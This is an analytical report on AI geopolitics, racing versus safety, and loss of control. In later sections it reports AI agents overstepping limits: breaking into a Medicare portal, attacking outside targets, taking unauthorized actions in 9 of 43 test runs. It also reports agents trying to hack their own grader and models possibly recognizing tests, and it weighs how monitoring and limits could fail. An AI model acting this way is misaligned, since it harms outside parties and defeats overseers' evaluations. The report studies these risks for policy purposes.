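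Matching a model's score isn't enough either, because using AI widely takes a lot of chips. Colin Kahl estimates in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. If their models were equally good and efficient, American companies could run about seven times as many copies as Chinese companies, though some of these would serve customers abroad. This may be the best argument for capability, apart from those that depend on recursive self-improvement.

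American chip policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Kahl expects this to help produce an "asymmetric" world in which American firms lead in the most advanced services, while Chinese firms spread cheaper AI abroad and put it into machines and factories. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) similarly argues that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheap open ones.

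Followers that rely on those cheap models also face a risk from Chinese export policy. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A country could therefore keep the Chinese models it has already downloaded, but would be less certain of getting the next ones on the same terms.

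The British politician Tugendhat, in *The New Bipolar World of AI*, concludes that sovereignty requires the ability to build and run advanced AI, not just access to someone else's. Few countries can afford this. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expect many middle powers to fall further behind the great powers, but also think slow adoption and social strain will make it hard for the leaders to turn AI into dominance. A middle power could reduce its risk more cheaply by using several suppliers and keeping enough chips at home to run an open model, perhaps a few months old, if those suppliers cut it off.

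### The conditions under which each side is right

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems in the US government, offer a way to organize the disagreement. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask whether AI will reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. The last column of the table below is an inference from their descriptions.

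| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main American task | Which matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and protect it | Capability |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead that nobody can match | Capability |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Build defenses while staying at the frontier | Both |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to prepare | Both |
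| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Keep innovating and get AI into wide use | Both |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into broad prosperity | Absorption |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than Chinese ones | Absorption |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American systems the world's default | Absorption |

Capability clearly decides the outcome only if superintelligence is possible and catching up is hard. Sullivan and Feldman treat an insurmountable lead as the extreme case of World One, not as their starting assumption. Even in World Two, they expect the leader to need a new social contract and protection against disruption at home. Absorption would then affect how well Americans lived, but probably not which country was ahead.

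Absorption matters most in worlds seven and eight, where AI has limits and others can copy it. But Sullivan and Feldman use "diffusion" mainly to mean the spread of a country's AI systems abroad. A state could outcompete others at this by offering cheap loans and data centers while treating its own displaced workers badly, so the best-governed country may not come out ahead even in these worlds.

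For now, the evidence best fits Worlds Three and Seven. Chinese companies are competing near the frontier and have copied public American models within months. It is uncertain whether superintelligence is close, but Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many lab leaders expect it within three to five years if current methods keep working. A successful crackdown on distillation could also make catching up hard and move the competition toward World One just as AI takes over more of the research.

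Chip controls are most valuable when catching up is hard. If China can make good enough chips itself, the controls become nearly useless, and if it catches up through theft or distillation, they mostly delay it. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to plan for the scenario they think most likely and then check how each policy would perform in the most dangerous scenarios.

### Whether AI could supply the missing governance

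A government that puts capability first could hope that AI will help it govern well. Advanced AI might find suitable jobs for displaced workers, identify failing rules and draft better ones. If so, a country with slow institutions could build the AI first and use it to improve those institutions afterwards.

Forecasting offers some support. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

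Governments mostly need answers to a harder kind of question, such as what would happen to unemployment if they taxed automation. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the problems researchers still have to solve. They are hard to score because a government either introduces the tax or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A forecast can also be accurate but misleading. Unemployment might usually rise after such taxes because governments introduce them when jobs are already disappearing.

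AI would help more with some parts of absorptive governance capacity than with others. It could tutor displaced workers, but a legislature would still have to pay for their living expenses. Someone would also need the authority to change a faulty rule, even if AI could find it within hours. Trust may be the hardest part for AI to help with, because people who distrust both AI and their government have little reason to welcome their government's use of AI.

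These tools also won't necessarily favor the leader. If companies sell them widely, a follower can buy them at the same time as the leader, and the countries whose agencies can put them to use will gain most. Those agencies would need enough knowledge to judge the tools' output, much as Cohen and Levinthal found that firms need their own expertise to use outside research. A government with too few experts to oversee AI would also struggle to recognize bad advice from it.

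## What the argument implies for safety versus speed

The absorption argument weakens the claim that slowing down for safety would put a country at too great a disadvantage, which is what people usually conclude if they think frontier capability decides the competition. The argument doesn't imply that slowing down is always better. Much depends on what the country would slow down.

### The case for speed

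The standard case for speed rests on three premises:

- The rival will not slow down, whatever the other side does.
- A lead in advanced AI is decisive, or close to it.
- Precautions use up so much of the lead that they cost more than the harm they prevent.

Few writers defend all three in this simple form. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a "narrow window to pull ahead". Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the starker view that whoever reaches artificial general intelligence first wins.

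RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the choice facing the United States and China as a game. Both might prefer that neither rushes, but each fears that slowing down could give the other a decisive advantage.

Whether a state benefits from racing depends on how much a lead is worth, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lead benefits the leader by 10 and harms the other state by 10, and each state that races suffers 4 in harm from accidents and disruption. If both race, neither gets ahead. The table gives the result for one of the two states, first with a lead worth 10 and then with a lead worth 3.

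| Value of the lead | This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Race | 6 | −4 |
| 10 | Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | Race | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | Hold back | 0 | −3 |

When the lead is worth 10, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and lose 4 each, although they would have lost nothing if both had held back. Holding back is better for each state, whatever its rival does, when the lead is worth only 3.

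The absorption argument casts doubt on the premise that the lead is decisive. If a well-governed follower can catch up, being first is worth less. If AI causes as much disruption as in Jackson's middle scenarios, racing also does more harm. A state gains by holding back alone whenever the lead is worth less than the harm from racing, so the rival's choice matters less, though the argument gives no reason to expect the rival to slow down. But if AI research compounds the leader's advantage, the lead could be worth far more, and absorption would then give a state little reason to hold back.

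Bauschard (2026) takes a similar position in *The Race to What?*. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and education would stop mattering.

Making a model of AI competition more realistic can make its predicted outcome worse or better. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round game in which cooperation produces the most growth but the two countries sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse and AI that escapes control.

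The premise that precautions are expensive is the easiest to check. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would cost perhaps 1–2%, while America has about ten times as much computing power as China. If a lab's computing power doubles every six months, losing 2% of it sets the lab back by about five days.

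That comparison is slightly too reassuring, because more computing power doesn't produce a proportionally longer lead. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, one analysis expected Huawei to have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026, yet Chinese labs remain close to the frontier. In early December, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind. Losing five days would barely reduce American labs' lead in public models, but pausing alone for three months could erase it. So the premise is false for most safety testing, though it may be true for a long pause by one country.

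### Three different speeds

Calls to speed up or slow down AI often conflate three activities: developing frontier systems, adopting AI, and building the capacity to cope with it. A country can do one quickly and another slowly. Singapore trained its workers and adopted AI early without building frontier models, while the United States leads in models but has been slow to set up its hub for labor data.

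Developing AI and using it may call for different speeds. Lehr and Restrepo's model, for example, supports a temporary tax on using automation but not slowing its invention. A government worried only about jobs could therefore let its labs work as fast as they liked and hold back deployment. One worried about losing control of AI might instead slow the labs while encouraging hospitals to use existing models.

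Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written about all three speeds. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September Amodei no longer thought it was enough to hurry the institutions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the improvement of the models themselves, in three steps:

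1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

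Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are much better to study, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He also expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve the American lead.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal, and a general slowdown would benefit whoever is ahead. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX also responded favorably, which could mean that the terms suit them or that everyone in the industry sees the danger.

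The three speeds are not completely separate, because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal. Amodei's essay was partly a response to another OpenAI incident, in which a large group of agents attacked outside targets and tried to hack the system grading them. A country that restricts only the use of AI would miss such cases.

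### How governments learn about harm

A government might hold back a technology until it finds out how harmful the technology will be. Economists have modeled this choice and reached opposite conclusions.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every sector can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back.

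A sector should adopt the new technology when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

N is what the sector produces with the new technology and O what it produces with the old one, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, λ is how soon it would tend to arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back. The bracket is the value of everything the sector would then lose. In it, δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of output, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. (This is the version for a new technology that is equally useful in every sector.)

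In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, people start out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. Each year without a disaster lowers that estimate, which falls to about 8% after 20 years. The table below uses their numbers in the condition to show how many years a sector should wait if the new technology adds 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points to annual growth.

| Yearly damage in a disaster | Adds 0.6 points | Adds 1.8 points |
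|---|---|---|
| Equal to output | 18 years | 9 years |
| Three times output | 35 years | 48 years |
| Five times output | 43 years | 59 years |

When a technology improves faster, adoption happens sooner in the safest sector but later in the others. Waiting makes sense in those sectors because the technology also becomes more destructive faster, and a short delay loses little of the large future gains.

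The exact waiting times deserve little weight because Acemoglu and Lensman chose the damage figures for illustration and call the uncertainty about the real values huge. Their more useful finding is that firms may adopt AI first in the sectors where it is most dangerous, because they ignore much of the damage they would do to others. A ban on using AI in the riskiest sectors until a set date can correct that order, but a tax at the same rate in every sector can't.

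Their answer depends on the model's assumption that people become more confident just because time passes without a disaster, however few sectors use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans rejects this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). He argues that if regulators discover harms only through real use, slowing adoption also delays that discovery, so faster adoption is generally better. The case for speed is even stronger if a country can reverse its decision.

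Suppose a medical AI has a fault that injures one patient in every 10,000 uses. If hospitals use it 100 times a day, the first injury comes after about 100 days, and if they use it 1,000 times a day, after about 10. At either rate, one patient on average gets hurt before anyone can know about the fault, so going slowly only postpones the benefits.

But suppose the hospitals then need 30 days to withdraw the system. In that time, they would use it another 3,000 times at the slow pace and injure 0.3 more patients on average, or 30,000 times at the fast pace and injure three more. If they could withdraw it in a day, the fast pace would injure only 0.1 more. The case for learning by use is therefore much stronger in a country that corrects mistakes quickly, and a country that can't yet do so should be wary of relying on it.

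Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The company learns about the dangers both as it scales up and as time passes, and it may know more than the regulator. It also cares too little about harm to others, or stands to gain too much from success.

The recommended policy is a cap on how far the company can take the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and raises it as reassuring evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and can do as it likes. This works because the company is willing to take more risk than the regulator. If it still stays below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and the regulator has no reason to push it forward.

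Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than the cap when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it cares about harm. Among policies with that guarantee, the cap is also the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. That matters for AI because companies can often persuade a government to drop a rule that no longer suits it.

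These models differ on where information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume it comes with time, Gans considers what happens if it comes with use, and Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both. The source probably differs between harms. Learning how AI tutors affect children requires letting some children use them, but a school can stop using one. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, and learning that from use would be too dangerous.

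Koh and Sanguanmoo also describe how going slowly can help even if nothing is learned, by giving people time to build institutions and technical defenses. A technology that would have been harmful this year may then be safe to use in five years. Absorption matters most directly here, because waiting is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to prepare. A government that delays AI for three years and builds nothing loses the gains it would have had and still faces most of the danger.

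Neither Acemoglu and Lensman nor Koh and Sanguanmoo include a rival country in their models. A state that followed their advice could fall behind one that didn't, and the models can't show whether that would matter. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

### Positions between racing and pausing

Several proposals aim to make fast AI progress survivable rather than to win the race or stop it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. This definition treats the speeds of capability growth and diffusion as fixed and concerns only the speed of adaptation. Controlling which systems companies build becomes harder as more companies can build them, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

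Adaptation can happen before, during or after the harm. With voice-cloning fraud, for example, banks could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, staff could call back on a known number before moving money, and the law could require banks to refund victims. None of these measures requires controlling who has the cloning software.

Helen Toner of CSET points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the best models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. An ability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. If a certain level of ability is enough to help a terrorist attack a power grid, governments can't keep it out of reach forever without very intrusive surveillance.

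The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also argues that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was possible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Once an AI model is public, its spread doesn't depend on any ingredient that is as hard to replace.

Toner calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for instance by helping water and power companies improve their security or by stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. They can also gain time by delaying the open release of the most capable models or by predicting dangerous abilities earlier. If testers predict an ability six months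 before it first appears, and open models match it three months after it appears, defenders have nine months to prepare instead of three.

Three months is not much time, since even the urgent PHP fixes took 71 days and rebuilding the security of a country's hospitals would take years. Toner accepts that several new threats arriving at once could overwhelm this strategy, and doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances that fast.

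The buffer could also shrink without a new model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe how people can get more out of an existing model by giving it more computing time, better tools or restricted data. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Safety tests before release may miss what users later get a model to do, so Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, recommend building societal resilience alongside rules for models.

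RAND's "Rideout" strategy applies similar thinking to war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to be able to withstand a rival's breakthrough by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They took the idea from developments that made the Cold War more stable, such as missile submarines. A country whose submarines could survive a surprise attack had less reason to panic and shoot first.

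Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds restraint and reassurance on both sides, as an alternative to threatening preventive war against a country that gets too far ahead. The four approaches act on different speeds:

| Proposal | Developing frontier AI | Spread and use | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing | Slower | Little change | More time for it |
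| Toner's adaptation buffers | Little change | Somewhat later for dangerous abilities | Much faster |
| Societal adaptation | No change | No change | Faster |
| Rideout | No change | No change | Faster, mainly against military threats |

A government could combine these approaches. Almost all of them include faster preparation, which is also the one part a country can pursue without knowing whether a lead is decisive. Preparation reduces the damage from AI if the lead turns out to be worth little, and makes the country a harder target if the lead is worth a lot. It still takes money and attention, and Rideout does not help a worker who has lost a job.

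### Whether better absorption justifies more speed

Absorption can also give states a reason to race, although its supporters usually present it as a reason for care. In the earlier game, a lead was worth 3, but a state held back because racing would do it 4 worth of harm. If better institutions cut that harm to 1, racing is again the better choice, whatever the rival does. When both states improve in this way, both race and each loses 1, whereas they lost nothing with worse institutions.

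Acemoglu and Lensman also note that, outside a race, faster adoption may become the best policy if regulation can prevent misuse. This is not a problem within one country. A hospital that can withdraw a faulty system in a day has good reason to try new systems sooner than one that needs a month.

A government may claim an absorptive capacity it doesn't have, because the capacity is hard to measure and a minister who wants faster adoption can always point to a training program. It may also assume that the capacity to handle one harm carries over to others. Good unemployment insurance is a reason to worry less about automating offices, but not about AI-designed viruses. A government could guard against both mistakes by speeding up only when it has demonstrated that it can handle the harm in question, for example through a drill in which hospitals switch off an AI system and carry on working.

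### Harms that cross borders

Resilience at home does little to prevent harm that starts abroad. Suppose that in the same game, each state that races also does 2 units of harm to its rival. When racing did 4 units of harm at home, both states held back and lost nothing. Now that better institutions have cut the harm at home to 1, each government acts sensibly for its own country by racing, and each state loses 3.

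This result would change if the new defenses also worked against foreign accidents, as backup power or tested recovery plans would. But they would have to be nearly perfect to bring the two states back to zero.

AI has already produced the kind of incident that domestic institutions can't contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs when a British government institute tested its hacking skills with an internet connection. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a misaligned group of agents could infect computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

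A small country with excellent regulators would suffer from such an attack even though it had no say over the company that caused it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI labs can now change global security faster than states can design rules. Good domestic governance can limit this kind of harm but can't replace agreements between countries. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, similarly regard some stability between the competing powers as a condition for building institutions that let people live safely with AI.

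### Loss of control

Absorption offers the least protection against AI that escapes human control. Toner excludes this risk from the argument for adaptation buffers. People have long adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have never had to deal with machines more capable than themselves.

The best public evidence on the current size of the risk comes from Anthropic and one of its reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to mid-July and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low. The company had called it "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

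Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it had. The report also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, or their behavior may change suddenly as they grow.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought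 its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review had its own limits, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In November, METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

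If METR is right, the main protection so far has been the models' limited ability, and each improvement removes some of that protection. Retraining programs and public trust can't make up for the loss. Limits on what agents may do and ways to run essential services without AI would help against a system that makes clumsy mistakes, but much less against one that understands the limits and works around them.

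For this risk, the speed of frontier development matters most. The absorption argument supports slowing it only indirectly, by suggesting that a country might lose less from giving up part of its lead than people in a race tend to assume. A government could instead keep going and slow down once the danger becomes clear, but it would need someone who could tell when that had happened. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods used in this case would detect a higher risk.
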